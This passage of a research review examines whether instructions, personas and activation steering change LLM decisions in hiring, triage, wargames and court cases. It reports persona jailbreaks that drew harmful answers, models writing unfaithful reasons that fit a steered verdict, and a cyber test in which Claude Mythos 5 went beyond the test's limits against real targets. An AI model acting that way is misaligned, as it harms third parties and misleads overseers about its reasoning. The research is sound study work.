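Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested whether telling five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to ignore gender changed how they rated job applicants. They converted 60 American résumés to a standard Japanese format and submitted each under 12 male and 12 female names. Without the instruction, the models rated women 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale. When told to disregard name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name, the models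 still rated women 0.14 points higher.

That reduction was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with the instruction having removed about 40 percent of the gap. With the instruction, preferences were somewhat smaller in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and larger in Llama 3.3. The researchers tried only one wording, and the results from Karvonen and Marks suggest that another wording might have done better or worse.

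Removing the names eliminated the gap because the male and female versions were then identical. Even so, the models gave the two copies different scores 17 percent of the time at temperature 0. When a placeholder replaced the name, GPT-4o refused 42 percent of requests. Other details can also reveal the same information as a name. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names but added membership of a college alumni group, Mistral favoured candidates from historically Black colleges by an average of eight points.

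Some newer models show little bias in hiring decisions even without an instruction, so an instruction has little to correct. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models short applicant profiles with no anti-bias instruction. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white candidates by about two points. Every later model either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black candidates by at most three points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

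The preferences seem to come largely from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared ten pairs of models, each with one version from before this training and one from after. After training, the advantages for women and Black candidates were about 5 times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates was 2.5 times as large. But the models also became 3 to 4.5 times as responsive to qualifications, so much of the increase may have come from the models starting to respond to the application at all.

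Wang and colleagues found that, across all the assistant models they tested, disabled candidates were selected 6 percent less often than otherwise identical candidates. None of the anti-bias experiments described above measured disability, so an employer cannot tell from them whether an instruction that reduces a preference for women would also reduce this penalty.

### Emergency doctors and routine patients

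Medical prompts often give the model a one-line role. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) told five medical language models to be an emergency physician, an emergency nurse or a helpful assistant, or gave them no role. The models then decided whether patients should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. The cases included 1,466 real emergency patients with a suspected stroke or a brief loss of blood flow to the brain, and 201 less urgent cases.

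The emergency roles raised accuracy on emergency patients by up to about 20 percentage points, but often lowered it by about ten points on less urgent cases. They also raised the rate at which the models recommended emergency care by up to 21 points. That increase alone would improve accuracy on emergencies and reduce it on other cases, so the roles may not have made the models any better at telling who was seriously ill.

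A family doctor persona might have done better on the routine cases, but the researchers did not test one. Their results show that an emergency role can worsen a model's performance on ordinary patients, which is a realistic risk if a hospital uses one system prompt for everyone.

Telling models to act as a "bold" or "cautious" emergency physician did not reliably control their recommendations. The largest model, HuatuoGPT-72B, recommended emergency care in 72 percent of cases as a cautious physician and 69 percent as a bold one. MedGemma-27B went the other way, recommending it in 85 percent of cases when cautious and 87 percent when bold. "Cautious" is ambiguous, as "realist" was in Horvat's appeal. A cautious doctor might send more people to hospital to avoid missing a stroke, or might hesitate to escalate without stronger evidence. Telling the model which mistake is worse would be a fairer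 test.

Three clinicians who co-wrote the study compared answers to patients' questions without knowing which persona had produced them. When they were at least 50 percent confident in a judgment about safety, they preferred the medical persona's answer 78 percent of the time. Abdullahi and colleagues had chosen the 50 pairs of answers so that three language models, used as graders, unanimously preferred the medical persona in half and the non-medical one in the other half. They take the clinicians' preference as support for the graders, but a clinician who always agreed with the graders would have chosen the medical persona about 50 percent of the time. The clinicians had little confidence in almost all their judgments about the reasoning behind the triage decisions, so it is unclear whether the personas improved that reasoning.

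Further training can also change a medical model's priorities. In a study of kidney allocation, Dickerson and colleagues found that training on a small number of examples often made models' choices, and their rare expressions of indecision, more like people's. Unlike a one-line role, the examples show the model which patient people would choose in a particular conflict.

### A simulated military crisis

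*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compares language models with human experts in a wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. Teams had 21 possible actions over two moves, and the simulated and human players agreed on about half of them. The researchers also described the players to the models, but the simulations did not account for the players' backgrounds and personal preferences.

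Describing a more hawkish team in the prompt would therefore not reliably show a military planner how such a team would respond. In the car-crash dilemmas, by contrast, a political persona changed GPT-4o's choices a lot. One possible reason is that a crisis scenario supplies many facts about what each side has done, while a car-crash dilemma leaves more room for the persona to affect the choice. The models also had to represent a whole team, and their simulated discussions contained little real interaction between players.

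The simulated teams also differed in how aggressive they were and how many actions they took, depending on whether the model wrote out a discussion between the players or just stated the team's decision. Results varied between models too. The study is from 2024, so these particular failures may not apply to current models.

### Did realism weaken the instructions?

The hiring experiments differ in several ways at once:

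| Study | Material about the candidate | Employer in the prompt | Gap also measured without the instruction? | Result with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | One paragraph | Usually generic | Yes | Nearly disappeared |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Résumé and interview transcript | Real school district | Yes | General pattern persisted |
| Karvonen and Marks | Résumé | Real company and its culture | No | 2 to 12 points by race |
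| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Résumé, up to 2,000 characters | Fictional company | Yes | No significant reduction |

Length alone does not explain the results well. Hoffstedde's team used fairly short résumés, and their instruction still had no clear effect. Karvonen and Marks used almost the same résumés in their simple and realistic tests, so the gaps grew without any extra information about the candidates. Gaebler's team found similar disparities in GPT-3.5 when they left out the interview transcripts, but they did not test the anti-discrimination instruction without the transcripts.

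Naming the employer is not enough to produce large racial gaps either. Gao and colleagues named real companies and locations in their prompts and found gaps of about three points or less. The longer description of the company's culture might matter, or the combination of that description with a full résumé. Karvonen and Marks ruled out the diversity statements as the main cause, but did not try adding an equally long text unrelated to hiring. Their demand for the top 10 percent of candidates is also hard to interpret, because it gave the model a competing instruction and moved many more candidates close to the cutoff for acceptance.

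The larger problem is that Karvonen and Marks included an anti-bias instruction in every prompt, so they did not measure bias without one. If an instruction reduced a model's gap from six points to one in a simple prompt, and from 15 points to ten in a realistic one, it would have removed five points both times. The realistic details would have increased the model's underlying bias without weakening the instruction, but an experimenter who measured only the one-point and ten-point gaps would conclude that the instruction had stopped working.

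## Why might an instruction change the reasons but not the verdict?

In Horvat's appeal, unlike in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, we know how the model decided without the instruction. GPT-4o's verdict was the same either way, and only its reasons changed. At least five explanations fit this result, and each makes a further prediction:

| Explanation | What should also be true |
|---|---|
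| Training text teaches the official view that judges only apply the law | A model that has only learned to predict text already decides as a formalist |
| Later training gives the model a character that respects rules | Weakening that character makes its verdicts less formalist |
| The model misunderstands realism | Spelling out what a realist would do changes the verdict, although the word "realist" does not |
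| The appeal is too one-sided for the instruction to matter | The same instruction changes verdicts in closer cases |
| The instruction mainly affects style, and the model fits its reasons to a verdict it reached in some other way | Forcing the opposite verdict produces equally fluent reasons for it |

More than one of these explanations could be true. For example, training text might make the appeal look one-sided, and GPT-4o might then have written realist reasons for a verdict that the instruction barely affected.

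### The official story of judging

Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o learned the "official story" of judging, in which the law consists of clear rules and judges have little discretion. John Roberts gave a well-known version in 2005, when he compared judges to umpires, who apply rules but don't make them. Many scholars and lawyers hold a more realist view, but Posner and Saran think it is "drowned out by the syllabus of a junior-high civics course".

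A model would learn much the same thing from judges' own opinions if those opinions leave out sympathy, as the federal judges' did in the war crimes experiment. It would see thousands of verdicts alongside legal reasons, but rarely what else had influenced the verdicts.

This could explain why models from several companies follow precedent, since they probably learn from much of the same text. It fits the result of the legal scholar prompt less well. GPT-4o followed precedent more closely as a scholar than as a judge, even though the official story is about judges and legal scholars are among the people most likely to doubt it.

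Posner and Saran write that their conclusion would not apply to models trained further with human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the training. But GPT-4o had already been trained this way, so their experiment can't separate the effects of that training from what the model had earlier learned from text. A better test would use a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the experimenter would have to present the appeal as a document and let the model complete the court's opinion.

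### A default character that respects rules

The later training gives a model a default character, usually a helpful and harmless assistant. If that character tends to follow rules, it might still determine the verdict when a prompt assigns a realist persona, and the persona might change only the vocabulary.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character in the activations of three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, including lawyer, jester and ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role. They used another model to remove answers that did not really play the role, then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one vector per role. Finally, they averaged the activations for the model's ordinary answers and subtracted the mean of the role vectors to get a direction they call the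 Assistant Axis.

Roles differed most in how closely they resembled the default assistant. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were close to it, and ghosts and bards were far from it. Models given a role close to the assistant, such as a lawyer, typically did the job but still identified themselves as language models. When the researchers shifted the models' activations away from the assistant, the models took on the role more fully. Qwen, for example, claimed to have been born in São Paulo when it played an economist.

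A judge is probably close to the assistant too, since judging resembles evaluating and reviewing. So "You are a realist judge" may produce an assistant that writes like a judge. But Lu and colleagues did not test how their models decide legal cases. They associate the assistant with both "flexible" and "methodical", so its character is not obviously formalist.

Persona prompts can also override a model's default character. Lu's team used prompts that assigned personas likely to comply with harmful requests, such as a violent extremist. The three models gave harmful answers 65 to 89 percent of the time, compared with less than 5 percent for the same kinds of questions without a persona. The researchers conclude that training ties models only loosely to the default assistant character. A prompt should therefore also be able to turn a model into a realist judge, but the extremist prompts were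 written specifically to defeat the model's training, whereas Posner and Saran added only a few lines to a long case file.

A persona can also change how a model evaluates its options, not just how it writes. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, then found a direction in its activations that predicted which tasks it preferred. Harmful tasks normally scored lower on this direction than harmless ones, but they scored higher when the model was given an evil persona. They found no clear sign of one fixed set of preferences shared by all the personas, which is evidence against the idea that the assistant still makes the decision whatever persona it is given.

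The default character may come largely from the training text. When Lu and colleagues pushed base models towards the assistant end of the axis, the models increasingly described themselves as helpful professionals, such as therapists and consultants. If later training mostly selects a character already in the text, the rule-following assistant and the official story of judging could be two stages of the same explanation.

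### What steering can test

If a realist prompt doesn't change the verdict, an experimenter can't tell whether the model failed to represent realism or represented it without letting it affect the decision. The prompt also supplies realist language that the model can repeat in its reasons. Activation steering avoids this second problem because it leaves the text alone and changes the model's internal state:

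**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

Here **h** is the activation at some point in the model, **v** is a direction, and α sets how far and which way to move the activation along **v**. A persona vector is one such direction. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers compute it by averaging the activations for answers that show a trait and subtracting the average for answers that do not.

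Suppose adding a "realism" vector makes a model reverse Horvat's conviction, but adding random vectors of the same length does not. This would show that something in the "realism" direction can cause a reversal. Merely finding that direction in the model would be weaker evidence, because a representation can correlate with a judgment without influencing it.

Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, ran a causal test of this kind on moral judgments. They gave Llama-3-8B unfinished sentences such as "Lying to save face is morally" and compared the activations at the last token with those for a nearly identical sentence, such as one about lying to save lives. Adding the difference to the model's activations raised the number of sentences it was more likely to continue with "acceptable" than with "wrong" from 253 to 278 out of 284.

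Only 57 of the shifts were clearly larger than those the same method caused in neutral sentences, such as ones about the weather. The researchers had checked beforehand which way each push moved the answer and reversed it if necessary, so the consistent direction of the shifts partly results from the design. Still, the experiment shows that a small internal change can move a moral judgment without any new instruction.

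*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) also tested a vector for the role of judge, along with vectors for a skeptic and a devil's advocate, all from Lu's collection. Two models answered philosophical questions in which the user had already stated an opinion, and all three vectors made them less inclined to choose the user's answer. Random vectors had little effect on Gemma, so the result there seems specific to these roles. On Qwen, random vectors also reduced agreement considerably, so part of the effect there may come from disturbing the model in any way.

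In one example, Gemma flattered a user who was playing John Locke. When a vector steered its activations towards a skeptic persona, it instead wrote "I must respectfully disagree", but it gave the same answer to the accompanying multiple-choice question. So even a direct change to a model's activations can alter its tone without altering its decision.

A vector's name does not reliably describe its effect. Kelkar and colleagues found that adding the scientist and contrarian vectors reduced agreement in Gemma, while subtracting them reduced it in Qwen. Sauter and Schirmer's vectors for moral context seemed to change a model's general willingness to break rules. Researchers would need to check what a "realism" vector changes before drawing conclusions about realism from it.

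The better method for changing a model's tone may not be the better one for changing its decisions. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared prompting with steering, which edits a model's activations, at making models express traits when the text was equally coherent. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting scored 96 out of 100 and several steering methods scored between 30 and 51, so prompts are very good at changing how a model sounds. But Karvonen and Marks greatly reduced hiring bias by editing activations when instructions alone had left it in place.

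### Does the model misunderstand realism?

Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o wrongly treats realism as defending the law on policy grounds. The simplest version of this explanation is that GPT-4o has not learned that a judge's philosophy can change the outcome.

The Fuller test counts against that. GPT-4o predicted that the five judges would disagree about Horvat, but its own verdicts did not diverge when it was told to apply such philosophies. Even if it copied the judges' votes from Fuller's story, it also wrote reasons connecting each philosophy to a verdict on Horvat, which would be hard to do if it treated all the philosophies as leading to the same result.

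Zheng and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They had models answer 14 questions about Supreme Court opinions, including one that contrasts formalism with pragmatism. They define formalism as applying rules strictly with little attention to policy outcomes, and pragmatism as considering practical results and social effects, so the contrast is close to the one between formalism and realism. This question was among the five on which the human annotators agreed most with each other, and among the five on which the models agreed most with the annotators, so current models can evidently recognise the difference.

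They can also use it to predict votes, as a comparison of their predictions with and without a profile of the justice's philosophy shows:

| Profile in the prompt | How often models predicted the Court's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| A justice who wrote for the Court | 83% |
| A justice who wrote the dissent | 59% |

The models probably remembered many of the Court's decisions, which would explain the 91 percent. Each profile moved them away from the Court's answer, so part of the change may come simply from a longer prompt. The 24-point gap between the two profiles is better evidence that the models were using the philosophy, but they still predicted the Court's answer in most cases where the profile belonged to a dissenter.

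When the researchers removed the question about conservatism and liberalism from the profile, the remaining 13 questions still raised overall accuracy by ten points, so the profile did not work just by revealing the justice's politics. When they gave the models one tendency at a time, 13 of the 14 improved predictions. The exception was the justice's attitude to precedent, the tendency most relevant to Horvat's appeal. Models may use that attitude badly, or it may be a weak predictor of how real justices vote.

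These results do not settle what happened in Horvat's case, because Zheng's team did not test GPT-4o or ask models to decide cases themselves. The model could still have misunderstood in a narrower way, knowing how realists vote but taking "use a realist approach" as an instruction about how to write the opinion. Posner and Saran encouraged that reading by asking for reasons that fitted the philosophy, because a model can choose its usual verdict and then look for realist arguments for it.

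### A one-sided appeal

Horvat's case might have favoured affirming so strongly that a short instruction about judicial philosophy could not change the verdict. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o, besides its suspected bias towards affirming, may have given Horvat's conduct more weight than either precedent or sympathy.

Posner and Saran's results with newer models fit this explanation. When the precedent was Šainović, those models affirmed almost every time, whoever the defendant was. Some showed sympathy effects, mostly in cases with Vasiljević, the precedent that supports reversal. Posner and Saran suggest that this precedent gives a model enough legal "cover" to respond to sympathy. A simpler reason is that sympathy is more likely to change a verdict when the other considerations are closely balanced.

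A habit of affirming probably does not explain the verdicts on its own. GPT-4o did not have to affirm or reverse under the legal scholar prompt, yet it still usually agreed with the conviction when the precedent was Šainović. The facts, the precedent or both must have mattered too.

An instruction that clearly pointed to reversal might have changed GPT-4o's verdict on Horvat. Nobody has reported telling the model that justice must prevail over precedent, or that it should reverse if Horvat's later conduct deserved mercy, so the evidence doesn't show that the verdict would have survived any instruction. In Zheng's study, a dissenter's profile changed many predictions, even though the models otherwise favoured the Court's answer nine times out of ten.

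### Reasons that fit a verdict already reached

A model's explanation can be plausible, meaning that it convinces the reader, without being faithful, meaning that it describes what produced the decision. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that fluent reasons show only that a model can generate reasons. On this view, GPT-4o reached its verdict by some process other than the reasoning in its opinion, then wrote the opinion in the requested style.

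Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether models settle on an answer before they write their reasoning. They gave five small models yes-or-no questions, including whether a social interaction was acceptable, and told them to think step by step. They recorded the models' activations just before the reasoning began. Using 500 practice questions for each task, they averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for those it answered "no". They then tested whether the resulting direction predicted the model's answers to new questions.

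The direction predicted social judgments almost perfectly. Given one question the model would answer "yes" and one it would answer "no", the direction ranked them correctly more than 99 percent of the time in all five models. For logic problems, it did so 69 to 88 percent of the time. Written reasoning also improved accuracy most on logic problems, so the models were probably working out more of those answers as they wrote.

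The researchers then added or subtracted the direction while the models were reasoning. This often reversed the answer, and more often than random vectors of the same length did. The models sometimes invented facts that supported the new answer. In one case, a model that had correctly answered a question about Lionel Messi changed its answer and wrote that he was a basketball player. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the conclusion did not follow from it.

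This shows that models can produce reasons to fit an answer that something else has determined, but not that their reasons are usually false when nobody interferes. Reasons given after a judgment can still be correct, as when a person sees at once that a remark was cruel and then accurately explains why. Written reasoning also sometimes affects the answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed more than half of its answers on one task, spotting historical anachronisms. Steering also rarely changed the answers of a reasoning model they tested.

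The war crimes experiment provides some similar evidence. GPT-4o gave broadly the same verdicts when it did not have to write reasons, so it didn't need the rationale to reach them. And when the legal scholar prompt made its verdicts vary with the defendant, its rationales still never mentioned sympathy, even though sympathy apparently affected the outcome.

Research on moral self-correction, in which a model revises its own answer to make it less offensive or biased, suggests how an instruction could affect mainly a model's wording. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) proposes that the instruction makes moral wording more likely without a corresponding change in the model's internal states. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that account but notes that self-correction still improves the output. That improvement is useful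 if the goal is inoffensive text, but a court also needs the instruction to affect the verdict, which these papers do not test.

Other studies find that models' reasons are often informative. In Kasat, Singh and colleagues' *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), 13 models explained their choices in six moral dilemmas. Another model classified the explanations by Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. Reasons and choices were fairly strongly associated overall, but a few models, including Llama 4 Scout, often gave reasons at a higher stage than the one the researchers assigned to their choices. This mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, and people at the same stage can make opposite choices.

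In the same study, however, telling the models to respond as a moral philosopher did not significantly change the stage of their reasoning. Most of their explanations were already at a high stage, appealing to rights and principles, so the role could not raise it much.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes a more practical approach by testing whether a model's explanation of one decision helps others predict its behaviour. Explanations helped on average, but the improvement on the paper's scale was only 6 percent for Moral Machine dilemmas, compared with 43 percent for predicting diabetes. About 7 percent of leading models' explanations were so misleading that every model trying to make the prediction got it wrong. In one of these, GPT-5.2 said it would avoid active measures when equal numbers of people were at risk. Explanations therefore contain information about decisions, but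 apparently much less in moral dilemmas than in medical prediction.

### When a model acts against its stated judgment

A recent security test shows a similar gap between a model's stated judgements and its actions. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that, in a later simulation of the situation, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often called attacking harmful when asked separately.

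The model's reasoning during the task may explain its behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that it often concluded that the people involved were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It may have fitted its beliefs to what it was already going to do, or it may have reasoned badly and then acted on the mistake. In either case, its answer to a direct moral question was a poor guide to what it did. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. A long hacking task is very different from a legal appeal, but the result suggests that a judicial model shouldn't be tested only by asking it what it thinks a good judge should do.

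### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The idea that models don't understand realism now looks weak, though they may still take "realist" as a request for a style of writing. The best-supported explanation for the unchanged verdict in Horvat is that the case was one-sided. This is compatible with GPT-4o having fitted its reasons to the verdict. The official story and the default character may still explain why the model favoured affirming so strongly in the first place.

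To separate these, an experimenter would need a model whose activations are open to inspection and which also exists as a base model. The experiment would use Horvat's appeal with Šainović and a second version on which the model's verdicts are nearly even. Instead of only counting verdicts, the experimenter would record how strongly the model favoured one:

margin = log P(affirm) − log P(reverse)

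When a model strongly favours one verdict, an instruction can change the margin without changing the verdict. To test for this, an experimenter would ask for the verdict before any reasons and compare three additions to the prompt: "use a realist approach", a plain instruction to put a just outcome ahead of precedent, and an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

If the realist instruction lowered the margin by a similar amount in both versions but changed verdicts only in the close version, the one-sidedness of Horvat's case would explain his result. If only the plain instruction lowered the margin, the problem would be the word "realist". If the realist instruction changed the opinions but moved the margin no more than the irrelevant sentence did, it would be affecting only their style.

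The experimenter could then steer the model towards reversal while keeping the realist instruction in place. If the model wrote equally confident realist opinions for reversal, that would show it can fit realist reasons to either outcome, much as Cox's models invented facts for answers they had not chosen. The experimenter could also give the base model the same appeal as a document to complete. If the base model favoured affirming as strongly as the finished assistant did, the official story would become a more likely explanation. If it did not, the later training would be the more likely cause, and pushing the assistant away from its default character should then make it affirm less often.

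## What should courts and other users do with these results?

Many judges already use AI, though mostly for tasks other than deciding cases. Researchers surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied (Northwestern University, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, 2026). More than 60 percent of the respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, most commonly for legal research (30 percent) and reviewing documents (16 percent). Only 17 percent used the tools weekly and 5 percent daily, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). The share of all federal judges who use AI could be quite different, because nearly four in five of those sampled did not reply.

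Arbitration has gone further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division, the AAA-ICDR, launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that need no oral hearing. Both parties must agree to use it, according to Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG. The system summarises each side's submissions, lets the parties check the summaries, and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and finalises. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the association trained it on more than 1,500 construction cases and expected to extend it to other subjects and larger sums during 2026. The system also relies on structured prompts, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator*, so their wording could affect who wins.

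### Two opposite risks

If a model ignores an instruction, its own tendencies may decide the case. Something similar happened when a prompt about human dignity made GPT-4 more willing to sacrifice people. A model that follows every instruction creates a different risk, because it gives whoever writes the prompt power over the outcome.

Whether a model should follow an instruction to excuse late filings depends on who had the authority to write it. In the earlier example, a woman filed her claim against the city three days late. Suppose the statute allows no exceptions, but a clerk adds "excuse delays that harmed nobody" to the court's system prompt. If the model obeys and lets her claim go ahead, the clerk has in effect amended the statute for everyone who files late. If the legislature had enacted that exception and the model still dismissed her claim despite the same prompt, the company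 that trained the model would in effect have overruled the legislature.

*Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) describes a similar choice for judges who ask models what a legal term ordinarily means. If every judge had to use the same model and prompt, rulings might become more consistent, but the value judgments would be left to the model's developers, whose design decisions judges cannot see. If judges could choose freely, they might go "LLM-shopping" for a model and prompt that support the result they want.

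Judges can already choose dictionary definitions that support the outcome they want. Pruss and Allen cite a Florida judge who struck down a mask mandate on public transport after choosing the narrower of two dictionary senses of "sanitation". They predict the same motivated reasoning with AI and call for research on how judges actually use these tools.

The parties can also influence a model through what they write. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, had a model answer questions that US appeals court judges had asked in the TikTok case. Many of its answers were impressive, but when a question misstated what an earlier case had decided, the model based its answer on the mistake. A lawyer who misdescribes a precedent might therefore change a model's verdict without giving it any instruction.

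### Supplying the law instead of a persona

Courts could try to guide a model with legal materials rather than with a judge's identity or philosophy. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, tested this on 13 freedom of assembly cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They used six models and ran one of them, GPT-5, at two levels of reasoning. Each model received a short official summary of the facts, decided whether the state had violated Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and explained why.

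Every prompt told the model that it was the Court, so the persona stayed constant. The researchers varied the legal material in six ways. The simplest prompt supplied no legal material. Another outlined the steps of the Court's analysis, such as checking whether the restriction was allowed by law and necessary in a democratic society, and added 16 questions to consider.

The other four used retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant material to the prompt. One searched the Court's guide to Article 11 for passages resembling the case. Another used a map of the doctrine that links each legal test to questions, precedents and examples. A third supplied both kinds of material side by side. In the fourth and most elaborate, GPT-5 first combined both kinds into a plan for the case, listing the questions to answer, the relevant evidence and the points most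 likely to be decisive. The model being tested still decided the verdict.

The table averages the results across the seven set-ups. The last column is a score from 0 to 1, based mostly on how language models graded the legal reasoning. The graders were among the models tested, so some may have graded their own answers.

| Material added to the facts | Verdicts matching the Court's | Quality of the answer |
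|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 0.64 |
| Outline of the doctrine | 75% | 0.64 |
| Passages from the guide | 80% | 0.68 |
| Map of the doctrine | 87% | 0.71 |
| Passages and map, side by side | 90% | 0.71 |
| Passages and map, combined into a plan | 96% | 0.78 |

Engel and colleagues' outline made no significant difference to the verdicts or the quality of the reasoning. Yet it did almost exactly what they conclude legislators could do to control AI, which is to require it to justify decisions in terms of existing doctrine. The improvement came from giving the models precedents and rules to work with, so a legislature that required only doctrinal language might see little improvement.

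The paper also reports a composite score that overstates the benefit of retrieval. When a model retrieved nothing, the composite should equal the answer score, but the reported figures are three quarters of it, as if those answers had scored zero for retrieval. The combined plan raised quality by 0.23 on the composite, but by 0.14 on the answer score, which treats all six versions alike. Part of the 0.14 gain is unsurprising, since the graders rewarded specific citations, which retrieval supplies.

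Adding material did not help every model. With more reasoning, GPT-5 matched the Court in 11 of 13 cases when it had no added material, but in only 7 when it had passages from the guide. A court therefore can't assume that retrieval will improve the model it has bought.

### Had the models seen the answers?

The Court publishes its decisions, so newer models may have learned the outcomes in training. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 could not have learned them, because their training data ended before the Court decided any of the 13 cases. With the combined plan, accuracy rose by about 22 percentage points for those two models and 23 for the others, so memorisation doesn't seem to explain the gain. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the newest models, matched only five of the 13 decisions without added material, which would be unlikely if it had memorised them.

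But answers could also have leaked in through the added material. The researchers used a 2025 edition of the Court's guide, which could discuss some of the 13 decisions. Unless they removed those passages, a search of the guide could have given a model an answer it had never seen. GPT-5, which wrote the combined plans, also had later training data than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. A cleaner test would use a guide and a planning model that both predate the decisions.

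The experiment also measures agreement with the Court, not resistance to manipulation. Engel and colleagues worry that parties will write their submissions to trigger favourable answers, but did not test this. They could test it by adding a slanted persona or a misleading brief and checking whether the legal materials kept the verdicts stable.

### A test before deployment

Before relying on a model, a court or employer could change four things in turn and check whether the decisions respond as they should:

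| What changes | Example in court | Example in hiring | What the decisions should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The governing rule | A binding ruling now excuses late claims from hospital patients | The job now requires a licence the applicant lacks | Follow the new rule |
| An irrelevant fact | The claimant is a convicted fraudster, not a nurse | The résumé has a different name | Stay the same |
| The wording | The prompt lists "dismiss" before "allow" | The prompt asks the same question in other words | Stay the same |
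| The instruction | "Excuse delays that harmed nobody" | "Give experience more weight than degrees" | Move as instructed, but only where the instruction applies |

A model needs to pass all four parts, because a program that dismissed every claim would pass the tests that change only irrelevant facts or wording.

The instruction test needs at least two cases. In one, the city inspected the bus on the day of the accident, so the late claim harmed nobody. In the other, the city scrapped the bus on day 91, before anyone had examined it. A model that follows the instruction should allow the first claim and dismiss the second. If it allows both, it may have treated the instruction as a hint to favour claimants.

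The experimenter should also move the sentence from the system prompt to the claimant's brief. In the brief, it is only an argument, and a weak one if the statute allows no exceptions. If it changes the verdict just as much there, the parties can instruct the model through their briefs.

Some starting cases should be close, because a small effect rarely changes a verdict as one-sided as Horvat's. Testing the changes in combination also helps, since a court that tested sympathy with only one precedent could miss an effect that appears with another.

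Finally, the court should write down the results it expects in advance. It needs to decide, for example, whether the model should obey an instruction that contradicts a statute, or refuse and alert the judge. Otherwise it could count either result as a success.

### How many runs, and how many cases?

Suppose a model affirms 90 percent of the time with one version of a prompt and 80 percent with another. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, an experimenter needs about

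*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

runs of each version. Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two affirmance rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 0.9 and 0.8, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 runs per version. With 25 runs of each, as in many of the experiments on Horvat's appeal, the experimenter would detect the difference less than one time in five. A smaller difference requires far more runs: about 680 per version to tell 90 percent from 85 percent.

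Showing that an irrelevant fact has no effect is harder still, because a result that is not statistically significant may just mean the test had too few runs. If a model affirms in 180 of 200 runs for the nurse and 180 of 200 for the fraudster, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference extends about six percentage points either way. Narrowing that to two points would take about 1,700 runs for each claimant. The court therefore has to decide how large an effect it could tolerate before it decides how many runs to pay for.

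Even 1,700 runs of one case would only reveal how the model decides that case. An instruction may have a large effect in one dispute and none in another. Let τ be the standard deviation of its true effect from case to case. If an experimenter tests *m* cases with *n* runs per version of each, the standard error of the average effect is roughly

standard error = √(τ²/*m* + 0.25/(*mn*))

The 0.25 comes from the affirmance rates of 90 and 80 percent. If τ is 20 percentage points, 10 cases with 200 runs each give a standard error of 6.4 points, while 100 cases with 20 runs each give 2.3 points with the same total number of runs. With only 10 cases, even unlimited runs could not bring the standard error below 6.3 points.

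In the human rights experiment, grouping the observations by case made the estimates much less precise. Engel and colleagues analysed 4,914 observations from only 13 cases. When they treated the observations as independent, the 95 percent interval for the benefit of the combined plan was about 19 to 26 points. When they grouped the observations by case, it widened to about 10 to 35. The plan still clearly helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. With the same grouping, the plain outline of doctrine could have lowered accuracy by about four points or raised it by as much as eight.

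The test cases should also resemble those the model will decide. Grimmelman and colleagues argue that passing the bar exam is weak evidence of ability at other legal tasks, and that success on one legal question may not predict success on another, even within a narrow field. They see more promise in routine work with plenty of past decisions to check against, such as finding an invalid clause in a rental agreement or a procedural mistake in a court filing.

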